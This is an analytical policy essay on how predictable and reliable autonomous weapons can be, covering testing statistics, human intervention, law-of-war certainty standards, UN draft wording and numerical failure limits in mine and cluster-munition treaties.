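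A weapon that keeps learning in the field can reinforce its own mistakes. A drone might strike a lorry it has mistaken for a rocket launcher, record the strike as a success and learn from it, which would make it more likely to attack the next lorry. An enemy could encourage this by putting out decoys that teach the drone the wrong features. Testers could freeze a copy of the weapon and test that, although IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* calls it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning. The results for the copy would become less relevant as the weapon in the field continued to change.

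There is little evidence so far about weapons that learn in combat. Homeland Security News Wire says that neither of two recent cases in Ukraine, one of them the Zaporizhzhia attack, involved a system adapting to battlefield data.

Ordinary software updates can cause a similar problem. In the Vals test, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses to satellite images. Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. These changes came from new models, not from learning in use, but a force that had tested the older version would still have been badly wrong about the newer one.

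### Systems that react to each other

Two autonomous weapons can each be safe when tested alone but dangerous together. Suppose rival countries both send patrol drones to a border. One country's drones switch on a targeting radar when another aircraft comes close, and the other country's drones treat a targeting radar as an attack and fire, though neither drone has malfunctioned. The two governments could have found the problem by testing the drones together, but neither would give its software to the other.

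Spazian and colleagues warn that such hidden interactions can create feedback loops between systems and between parts of a single system, and that machine learning may make them more likely. The number of combinations alone makes these interactions hard to find. Ten drones with five operating modes each have 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible combinations of modes, before testers vary the weather or the enemy's behaviour.

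Developers are now building weapons with many such internal connections. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration by the US company Scout AI in which an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models. The smaller models ran on a ground vehicle and drones, and each issued its own commands. One drone destroyed an unarmed truck. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

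Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects others. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown operators that a backup valve was closed. Operators also took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open.

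The theory explains why careful organisations still have accidents, but "inevitable" accidents may be frequent or rare. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, but they crash very rarely. The theory is more useful as a reason to limit the damage from failures that designers did not foresee.

### Hours over a wide area

The longer an autonomous weapon searches, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If a drone wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 to its target profile, and the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false match after passing *N* civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>. With the same software, that chance is about 5% for 50 vehicles and about 86% for 2,000.

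The commander's information also becomes less accurate over time. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, whereas the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours.

Traveling a long distance can expose a system to conditions that its testers never thought of. When eight US F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed that crossing it would make the software fail.

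### Operators who misread the machine

A system can surprise the person using it even when it behaves exactly as its engineers expect. Scharre notes that when a Patriot shot down the US Navy jet in 2003, the operator apparently did not realise or remember that the system was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as it was made ready. An engineer who knew the settings could have predicted the launch.

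Complicated automation makes such mistakes more likely. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots identified the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds. But they then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes the confusion partly to poor displays and opaque automated processes.

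Better training and clearer controls can reduce this kind of unpredictability without changing the weapon's targeting software. But an operator cannot learn from them how a neural network will classify an object it has not been trained or tested on, since even its designers may not know.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run a weapon through *n* trials without a failure and want to know how high its true failure rate could still be.

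Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

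| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 60,000 | About 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

(The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is accurate only for larger numbers of trials.) A single successful demonstration, like the strike on the Swedish test range, therefore rules out only very high failure rates. Even 300 trials without a failure do not prove that the failure rate is below 1%, since a weapon that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in 20. If the weapon fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

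Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. To show in advance that the Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, roughly its rate in Iraq, testers would have needed about 60,000 simulated or real sorties without a mistake. That figure may understate the problem, because one sortie could bring an aircraft within view of several Patriot units. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion.

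The 3/*n* rule also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred trials without a failure in a European forest do not establish any failure rate for a desert. If testers divide the 300 trials equally among ten environments, the 30 in each give a bound of about 10% for that environment. A single figure for all ten combined would hold only if commanders used the weapon in the same mix of environments.

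The trials must also be independent. If a drone recognises 30 lorries parked in the same field on the same afternoon, that counts as fewer than 30 separate tests, because whatever helps it recognise one lorry probably helps it recognise the rest. Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but any mistake in the simulated world will affect them all. For example, a simulator that left out the date line would not have exposed the F-22 fault, however many flights it ran.

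Inspecting the software helps, but not enough to replace trials. Scharre cites estimates that even very rigorous checking leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, although most would probably never matter in combat. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues also cite formal proofs since the 1950s that people cannot always predict what artificial systems will do. One of these, Rice's theorem, shows that no general method can answer every question about how any program will behave. Engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs, especially small ones.

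UNIDIR calls the failures that remain after testing "known unknowns" because people know that an autonomous system will fail at some point, but not how or when. Testing is much better at finding faults and comparing versions than at showing that no faults exist. To find faults, testers should choose the hardest and strangest conditions they can think of. They also need separate, representative trials to estimate how often the weapon will fail in ordinary use, because deliberately difficult tests would overstate the failure rate.

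### How much can it do before someone stops it?

Since testing cannot rule out failure, Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person can intervene. He defines risk as the probability that the weapon stops behaving as its operator intended, combined with the consequences if it does. A human who approves each strike may not prevent the first mistake, but can usually prevent it from happening again and again.

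The potential damage depends on the weapon's power, range and ammunition, how quickly it attacks, the type of target, and how long someone takes to correct a fault. Suppose a drone with four missiles can strike every two minutes, and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the drone. The drone could make five wrong strikes in that time, but it runs out of missiles after four. A supervisor who needed three minutes could prevent at least two of those four strikes.

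Scharre illustrates the argument with four radar-hunting weapons. They might all use the same sensor and software, and so make the same mistake.

| Weapon | Where and when a fault can cause harm | Wrong strikes before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A small area, for a few minutes | One per missile already launched |
| Harpy | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | One per Harpy already launched |
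| Drone that needs approval for each strike (hypothetical) | Only near a target that a person has approved | Usually one |
| Drone that needs no approval (hypothetical) | Potentially thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A fleet can also fail together, because every copy of the software has the same faults. If 50 drones, each carrying four missiles, met the conditions that triggered a fault, they could make 200 wrong strikes. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would all make the same mistake.

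That contrast is fair for people who judge independently, but weaker for people who rely on the same software. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, shared a culture of trusting the system. If the same false target appears on 50 screens, many operators may approve it. The operators could still stop after the first reports of a mistake, which drones without a radio link could not do.

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. In a hypothetical case, a drone with an operator makes one wrong strike in every 100 missions, while a drone without one fails in only one mission in 1,000 but then fires all four of its missiles at the wrong targets. Over 10,000 missions, the drone with an operator would make 100 wrong strikes and the autonomous one only 40. But if a shared fault caused the 40, they might all happen on the same afternoon, perhaps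 against the same column of friendly troops. A commander might reasonably prefer the drone with an operator for that reason, even though it makes more wrong strikes on average.

An autonomous weapon could also start a war. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that can return might patrol a border during a crisis and fire at an enemy radar when its commander wanted no shots at all, even if it followed its target profile perfectly. Scharre uses the example of Stanislav Petrov to show what a person can add. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He thought it absurd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov's reason for doubting the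 warning could not have come from the system's own data, although one good decision does not show how often people get such decisions right.

### Which remedies make a weapon more predictable?

The main technical remedies fall on different sides of Scharre's distinction between the probability of failure and its consequences.

| Remedy | Does it make the weapon's choices more predictable? | Does it limit the damage? |
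|---|---|---|
| Narrower target profile | Yes, by reducing the number of objects that can trigger an attack | Somewhat, if it also excludes targets near civilians |
| Frozen software | Yes, by removing changes after testing | No |
| Runtime monitoring | Partly, if it recognises unfamiliar conditions | Yes, if it stops the weapon in time |
| Limits on area and time | Not for any given object, but they make it easier to foresee which objects the weapon will meet | Yes |
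| Remote deactivation | No | Yes, if the link works and someone notices the fault |

**Narrower target profiles** address the problem most directly. A drone might attack only objects that look like an air-defence vehicle and emit the right radar signal. If each test wrongly accepts one lorry in 100, and the errors are independent, one lorry in 10,000 will pass both. The benefit is smaller if one decoy can fool both sensors. The drone will also miss more real targets, such as air-defence vehicles with their radars switched off, so commanders will be tempted to loosen the profile.

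**Freezing the software** after testing ensures that the weapon in the field runs the version that testers examined. It doesn't make the weapon more predictable in unfamiliar terrain, and it gives the enemy more time to find a trick that works on every copy. Engineers will eventually need to update the software to fix these problems and repeat any tests that the change might affect. Freezing is still a sensible default because it completely removes one cause of unpredictability and inspectors can easily check it.

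**Runtime monitoring** means adding a separate program that monitors the weapon while it operates and can stop it. A simple monitor might block a third strike when the commander has authorised only two. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, but it does not check whether the first two targets were right. A more ambitious monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data and stops the weapon from firing when it detects one. That could prevent some mistakes, but the monitor has to recognise unfamiliar scenes reliably, and confidence scores are a poor guide. A monitor that accepted any match above 99% confidence would have accepted the images of static and wavy lines in the 2015 experiment.

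Spazian and colleagues also caution that safeguards can introduce new risks. Backup systems make the whole system more complex, and operators may check less carefully if they believe a safeguard will catch any error. A force should therefore test the weapon together with its monitor and operators, instead of assuming that each extra layer makes the weapon safer.

**Limits on area and time** help mainly by reducing how many civilian vehicles a drone encounters. They do not make it better at distinguishing a tractor from a tank. In the earlier example, a drone that passes 50 civilian vehicles instead of 2,000 has a 5% chance of a false match instead of 86%. Planners can also study a small area more closely. How much the limits help depends on the location, since half a square kilometre around a market may contain more civilians than a hundred square kilometres of desert.

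These limits can fail too. A drone that relies on satellite navigation may leave its permitted area if the enemy feeds it a false position. An onboard timer that disarms the warhead after 20 minutes does not depend on navigation or a radio link, and testers can check it by letting it run for the full 20 minutes.

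## How much uncertainty do existing rules accept?

The law of war allows for the fact that attackers will sometimes hit the wrong people, but it specifies no acceptable error rate. The standard for commanders is what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. The UN drafts on autonomous weapons take the same approach, using words like "adequately" rather than numbers. Two older treaties, on mines and cluster munitions, set technical limits instead.

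### Reasonable mistakes

Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal called this obligation "high but not absolute". According to *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020), the committee also left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. If a commander has one surveillance drone and two urgent targets, watching both for an hour may not be feasible, so attacking one of them could be lawful even though the commander knows less about it than about the other.

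Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian "in case of doubt", but the article does not define how much doubt is enough. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever attack a person. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. This clarifies the threshold a little, but the declaration does not quantify "substantial".

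Courts also have to ignore hindsight. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that under the resulting "Rendulic Rule", different attackers face different standards. An infantryman clearing a trench must not shoot an enemy he can see is badly wounded, but a pilot strafing the same trench may be unable to tell, in which case he can lawfully kill the same man.

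Wood applies this to autonomous weapons. What anyone can expect a weapon to recognise depends partly on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. Attackers must also choose their weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, so a force with a better weapon at hand may have to use it. Without that duty, a force would benefit from buying poor sensors, because less would be expected of its weapons. The information that counts would also include test results, so a commander who could have read that a drone often mistakes tractors for tanks can't claim to have been surprised when it does.

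People can apply these standards without putting a figure on them, but software usually cannot. Somebody has to decide whether a drone fires when its match is 80% certain or only at 95%. If the scores are accurate, the drone will be wrong about one in five of the objects it scores at exactly 80%. The law does not set a threshold, so the weapon's developers or users end up deciding how much error to accept.

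### How sure must an attacker be?

Scholars disagree about whether the required certainty should depend on what is at stake. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects the "Balancing Approach" that leading states, scholars and practitioners have adopted in the absence of clear rules. Under this approach, soldiers need more or less certainty, and must accept more or less risk to themselves and their mission to avoid killing civilians by mistake, depending on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations.

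A simple model shows what is at issue. Let *p* be the probability that a person is an enemy fighter, *a* the military value of killing that fighter, and *h* the harm done if the person turns out to be a civilian. A pure balancing rule would allow the attack when the expected value exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

Rearranging gives *p* > *h* / (*a* + *h*). If *a* and *h* are equal, the attacker must be more than 50% sure. If the suspected fighter is important enough that *a* is four times *h*, anything above 20% is enough. The rule would then permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, just because the person would be a valuable target if the suspicion were right.

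Few supporters of balancing would go that far, and the presumption of civilian status seems to forbid it. But balancing alone doesn't set a minimum level of certainty, so the minimum has to come from somewhere else. A fixed minimum can also be too strict. If soldiers always had to be 90% sure, they would have to hold fire against someone they thought was 85% likely to be about to detonate a bomb in a crowd.

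*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) criticises the tendency to treat certainty as one particular threshold. Schmitt also welcomed a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, which tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. He noted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that some doubt does not always prevent an attack.

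The earlier manual had denied that the law contained any presumption of civilian status. In a critique quoted in the same Lieber Institute post, Schmitt and others had proposed in 2016 that the presumption should apply in any of these cases:

- the commander has little or no reason to think the person belongs to enemy forces or is taking part in hostilities
- most of the evidence suggests that the person is a civilian
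- the officer is "not fairly confident that the person is a lawful target"

The last condition makes the first two almost unnecessary, because an officer in either of those situations could hardly be fairly confident. It also seems to require more than a bare majority of the evidence. The 2023 wording is looser, because information can "indicate" that someone is a fighter without making an officer fairly confident of it.

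The strictness of these standards also depends on the kind of war lawyers have in mind. Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort among military lawyers to prepare the law for large-scale combat between major powers. These lawyers accept the law but want to avoid interpretations that they consider unsustainably restrictive for commanders. If they succeed, "feasible" and "reasonable" could come to allow more error without any change to a treaty.

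### Near certainty in US strike policy

The United States has sometimes required more certainty than the law does. In 2013 President Barack Obama set rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. The rules normally required "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. President Trump's 2017 rules lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty". President Biden restored the higher standard in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened the rules again in 2025.

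Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* points out that the first condition concerns whether a specific individual is present, not whether that individual is a lawful target. The condition therefore has less to do with the law than it seems. Suppose intelligence officers know that everyone in a camp is an enemy fighter but are unsure whether the group's leader is there. A strike could be lawful even if the leader is away.

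The second condition matters more for civilians. On one reading, it also covers mistakes about the target, because a commander who isn't nearly certain that the target is a combatant can't be nearly certain that no non-combatant will die. On that reading, a commander using an autonomous weapon would have to keep civilians out of the blast radius and also ensure that the weapon has a very low rate of false matches wherever it might encounter them.

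Neither phrase came with a percentage, and the conditions did not apply to the air war in Iraq. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition strikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. According to Just Security, they found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate below 0.7%. Many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that led the coalition to mistake civilians for combatants. Others seemed to occur because civilians were near a genuine target. The strikes may not have been a representative sample, but a gap that large suggests commanders may not know how much error they are accepting.

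### A cleaner with a mop

Wood argues that a commander may even use an autonomous weapon knowing that it will shoot some civilians by mistake. In Wood's example, an enemy headquarters in a city usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians.

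To many people, the drone looks worse in one respect, because it aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect of destroying the building. Wood replies that the law governs the attacker's decision, and the attacker directs both weapons at the headquarters. After launch, the drone only carries out a process, much as a shell follows its path, so its expected mistakes count as incidental harm. Since attackers must minimise that harm, Wood concludes that using the bomb would be unlawful.

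The comparison with the bomb is persuasive, but it sets a very low standard for the drone. By the same reasoning, a drone that the attacker expected to shoot nine civilians would still be preferable to a bomb that killed ten. On Sari's account of verification, the attacker would also have to have a person check each image first, if that were feasible and more reliable.

Wood's example also shows why IHL sets no single acceptable error rate. If mistaken shootings count as incidental harm, the number a commander may accept depends on the target's military value. An attack expected to kill three people by mistake could be lawful against a headquarters but unlawful against a minor supply store, even with the same drone. The commander also needs a reasonable estimate of those mistakes before launch, which is why much of the legal debate is about predictability.

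### Predictability as a legal test

In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It gave their indiscriminate effects as a main reason. The proposal covered a weapon's use as well as its design, so using a weapon in a city could be banned even if using it on an empty sea was allowed.

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, which makes it hard to separate predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. Real weapons are unlikely to be completely predictable, and no military would want a completely unpredictable one. They add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

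The objection that predictability is a matter of degree is correct, but it does not defeat the ICRC's proposal, because laws often set limits on a continuous scale, as speed limits do. However, the ICRC's limit depends on the word "sufficiently", which leaves someone else to decide how much predictability is enough. Wood would decide this separately for each mission, so less predictable weapons would have fewer permissible uses.

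A predictable weapon can still endanger civilians. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* notes that missiles homing in on the strongest radio source will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if a commander uses them near one. The article also questions whether people need to understand how a system works to rely on it. Handlers can predict a combat dog's behavior from experience without knowing how it thinks. This is a reasonable challenge to the ICRC's requirement that users be able to explain a weapon's effects, although a handler has usually watched the dog in far more situations than testers can arrange for a new weapon.

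Lawyers have proposed several other tests. Hua discusses two of them before adding a third.

Under Alan Schuller's test, no person has to approve or supervise a weapon's attacks if an operator can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. The operator has to predict only its legally relevant behaviour. A drone could take an unexpected route, for example, as long as its choice of targets was predictable enough. Schuller considers near-certainty unattainable because software is complex and battle is confusing. But he thinks any standard below reasonable predictability would encourage operators to blame the computer for violations.

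Peter Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence" keeps people more involved. A weapon must be able to trigger human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians in it, and people must be able to override its machine learning at any time. They don't have to intervene if the weapon can do the job at least as well as they could. Margulies considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the danger.

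Hua accepts Schuller's minimum but thinks it lets developers stop too early. Under Hua's "optimal predictability", developers must achieve reasonable predictability and then, as far as feasible, maximise the probability that the weapon complies with the law. If two versions of the software both met that minimum, the force would have to use the one less likely to hit civilians. Hua also wants testers to try each weapon with many operators, because some people trust a machine too much and others override it when it is right.

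Hua also argues that the law might sometimes require a weapon that people cannot override. In her example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor would probably switch to target Y because it looks more obviously lawful. Hua first supposes that Y would kill fewer than ten, which would make the supervisor right to switch. Her argument works only if the weapon's surprising choice would kill fewer people than the supervisor's. Such cases are possible, but a force would need strong evidence that they were more common than cases where the supervisor caught a real mistake.

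Another approach, from the ethics of war, is the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that soldiers must do more than avoid intending civilian deaths. They must also take due care by actively trying to reduce those deaths and accepting some risk to themselves. *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) links this idea to the behaviour of autonomous weapons. Wood cites the paper when discussing the concern that unpredictable features could make a weapon's use inherently indiscriminate. For a commander, due care would mean gathering more information or choosing a safer method, even if that slowed the mission or exposed troops to some danger.

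The differences are clearest for a hypothetical drone that has performed well in tests, keeps learning, has no radio link, and hunts tanks in an almost empty desert.

| Test | Could a force use the drone? |
|---|---|
| Effects sufficiently understood, predicted and explained (ICRC) | Perhaps, because few civilians are nearby, but users may be unable to explain its choices |
| Reasonable predictability (Schuller) | Yes, if the tests still apply to what the drone has since learned |
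| Dynamic diligence (Margulies) | No, because nobody can override it |
| Optimal predictability (Hua) | Yes, on Schuller's condition, if no feasible version is more likely to comply |
| Due care (Walzer) | Only if the force has taken real steps to reduce the remaining risk, even at some cost to itself |

Giving the drone a radio link would satisfy part of Margulies's test but would not make its choices easier to predict. Freezing its software would help it pass Schuller's test but not Margulies's. Moving it to a busy road would make every test harder to pass, although none sets a limit on the number of civilian vehicles.

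### "Adequately", "significantly" and "as much as possible"

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS contains several words that implicitly set a tolerance for uncertainty. A drafter who tries to remove them will see that their effects differ.

| Wording | What it leaves open | If drafters removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects | How likely an unexpected effect may be | Users might have to anticipate every effect, which nobody can do with any weapon |
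| The weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters | How far it may extend its own search | It could not add a minute or a metre without a person |
| States review changes with a "significant" impact on targeting or expected effects | Which updates escape review | Any change with some impact would need a review |
| States take measures against bias "as much as possible" | How much bias may remain | Almost any measure might be enough |
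| A defined perimeter and a limit to military objects "minimize the likelihood" of civilian harm | How likely the harm may still be | If "prevent" replaced it, one civilian casualty could count as a failure |

"Adequately" is the hardest word to remove. Without it, the text would either forbid every weapon or, more likely, governments would interpret it as if the word were still there. Defining what counts as adequate would be more useful.

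"Significant" is easier to remove from the clause on reviews. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, asked states to delete the word because it could permit overly lenient interpretations. Small changes can add up. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for targets, and each of ten updates adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate. A developer could call every update insignificant, although together they would double the error rate. But without the word, reviewers might spend time on trivial changes and have less time for dangerous ones. Drafters could avoid both problems by keeping the word and measuring each change against the last version that lawyers reviewed.

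Deleting "as much as possible" might weaken the text, even though the phrase looks like a loophole. Without it, states would have to "implement measures to prevent and mitigate" bias, and a single training session would count as a measure. With it, they would have to do all they can. The phrase still sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. A limit matters because, as Stop Killer Robots also told the group, people can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it.

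"Minimise" has the same limitation. Suppose a commander can choose between a plan with a 10% chance of killing a civilian and one with a 30% chance. Minimising the risk means choosing the first plan. If only the second is available, the commander has minimised the risk at 30%, and only the proportionality rule could still prohibit the attack.

The text's main prohibition on unpredictable effects uses the words "as required by IHL" instead of a qualifying adverb. The ICRC argued in August 2026 that this prohibition, together with a requirement for predictable and reliable functions, would put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The expert group later dropped the requirement for predictable and reliable functions. The remaining prohibition refers back to IHL, which in turn refers to what is feasible and reasonable.

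### One mine in a thousand

The CCW already has a protocol with numbers in it. Its amended protocol on mines, which states adopted in 1996, has a technical annex for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design and build these mines to meet two limits:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

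The second limit depends on a backup called self-deactivation, in which the mine permanently stops working because a component it needs, usually the battery, runs out. If 10% of the mines fail to explode and at most 0.1% may still work, the backup can fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, and up to ten could still kill someone after four months.

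States accepted specific numbers here, so a critic can argue that ten live mines are too many, or that 1,000 possibly live mines in the second month are far too many. A standard such as "adequately reliable" doesn't allow that argument because it sets no number to dispute.

The numerical limits do not apply to every mine. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet them inside marked and guarded areas that keep civilians out. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no numerical limit and requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States could also delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years.

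Many governments decided that no failure rate was low enough to permit anti-personnel mines that their victims set off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits these mines, however reliably they later destroy themselves. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that the treaty does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. The ban therefore depends on who sets off the mine.

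The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions takes another approach. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but its definition leaves out a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
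- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

None of these limits is a failure rate, so an inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and look for the electronics without firing anything. The limits also cap the damage, because nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds, whereas older weapons could scatter hundreds.

The third condition requires a degree of autonomy. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that descend over an area, search for an armoured vehicle and fire at it. The drafters treated this ability as a safeguard because it avoids saturating a whole area with explosives. The treaty sets precise limits on the danger from duds but does not specify how often a submunition must pick the right vehicle. It leaves mistaken targeting to the general law.

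### What clearance teams found

Measured failure rates have been much higher than official ones. During the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used about 118,000 mines designed to self-destruct. The Pentagon put the failure rate at about one in 10,000, which would have left around 12 unexploded mines. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance contractor had found more than a thousand in one part of Kuwait alone. The true rate was therefore at least close to one in 100, roughly a hundred times the official figure.

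The Pentagon's claim was badly wrong, but the mines may have been within the limits that states later adopted. A rate of one in 100 would meet the protocol's 10% limit on failures to self-destruct. The count also does not show how many of the mines could still have exploded, since most of their batteries had probably run down.

The Israeli M85 submunition also had a self-destruct mechanism. British tests of its own version had found a failure rate of about 2%. After Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon in 2006, Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears explosives, examined strike sites with military researchers and a weapons consultant. Their 2007 analysis put the failure rate at about 10%. At that rate, a shell carrying 49 submunitions would leave about five duds instead of one. The finding strengthened the case against a treaty that would have exempted any cluster munition with a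 low enough failure rate in tests.

Tests differ from combat in many ways that affect whether a fuse works. Testers may fire new ammunition onto hard, flat ground, while armies fire older stock into mud, trees and rooftops.

The protocol's limits apply to how manufacturers design and build a mine, so a high failure rate in one war would not by itself prove a violation. The annex also does not require armies to count or report failures. In Kuwait and Lebanon, outsiders could estimate the rates because unexploded weapons remained on the ground. An autonomous weapon that hits a lorry instead of a rocket launcher leaves only a wrecked lorry, so outsiders could not count such mistakes without the force's records.

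## How should a regulator state the risk it accepts?

A regulator should specify which harm it measures, how much is acceptable under what conditions, and what happens if a weapon exceeds that limit. The choice of measure matters as much as the limit, because a weapon that misidentifies only 1% of the civilian objects it scans can still direct a third of its attacks at the wrong targets.

Few proposals are this specific. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argues that most policies for managing the risks of AI in war rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, could find no formal system for managing these risks in the United States or internationally.

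### One per cent of what?

Suppose a group of armed drones scans 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles. The software flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. The drones attack every object the software flags.

On average, the drones will attack 19 of the 20 military vehicles and about 10 of the other 980 objects (980 × 0.01 = 9.8). About 10 of their 29 attacks, or about a third, will be wrong. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the drones will make about one wrong attack for every 19 correct ones, so about 5% of their attacks will be wrong.

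| Way of stating the error | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Per non-military object scanned | 1% | 0.1% |
| Per engagement | 34% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack per mission, if errors are independent | Over 99.9% | 62% |

A developer who wanted the drones to look safe would quote the first row. People living in the search area would probably care more about the last row, since even the improved drones would attack something by mistake on about six in ten missions.

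A regulator can also work backwards from the result it wants. Let *D* be the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of scanned objects that are military. The share of engagements that are wrong is then:

*F*(1 − *b*) / [*Db* + *F*(1 − *b*)]

To keep this share to 1% in the example, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to show the software about 15,000 varied non-military objects without a false alarm to establish that with 95% confidence.

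The word "accuracy" is even less useful. In January 2024 SIPRI invited government advisers, military lawyers and other experts to Stockholm to assess some imaginary weapons. One was the Alpha-100, an anti-tank loitering munition described as recognising targets with 85% accuracy on open ground in clear weather. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports that many participants thought 85% was too low for any use. Others said it depended on the target, the surroundings, the alternatives and how the weapon failed, since a munition that misses and hits the ground may hurt nobody. The participants agreed that a weapon with 50% accuracy or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances.

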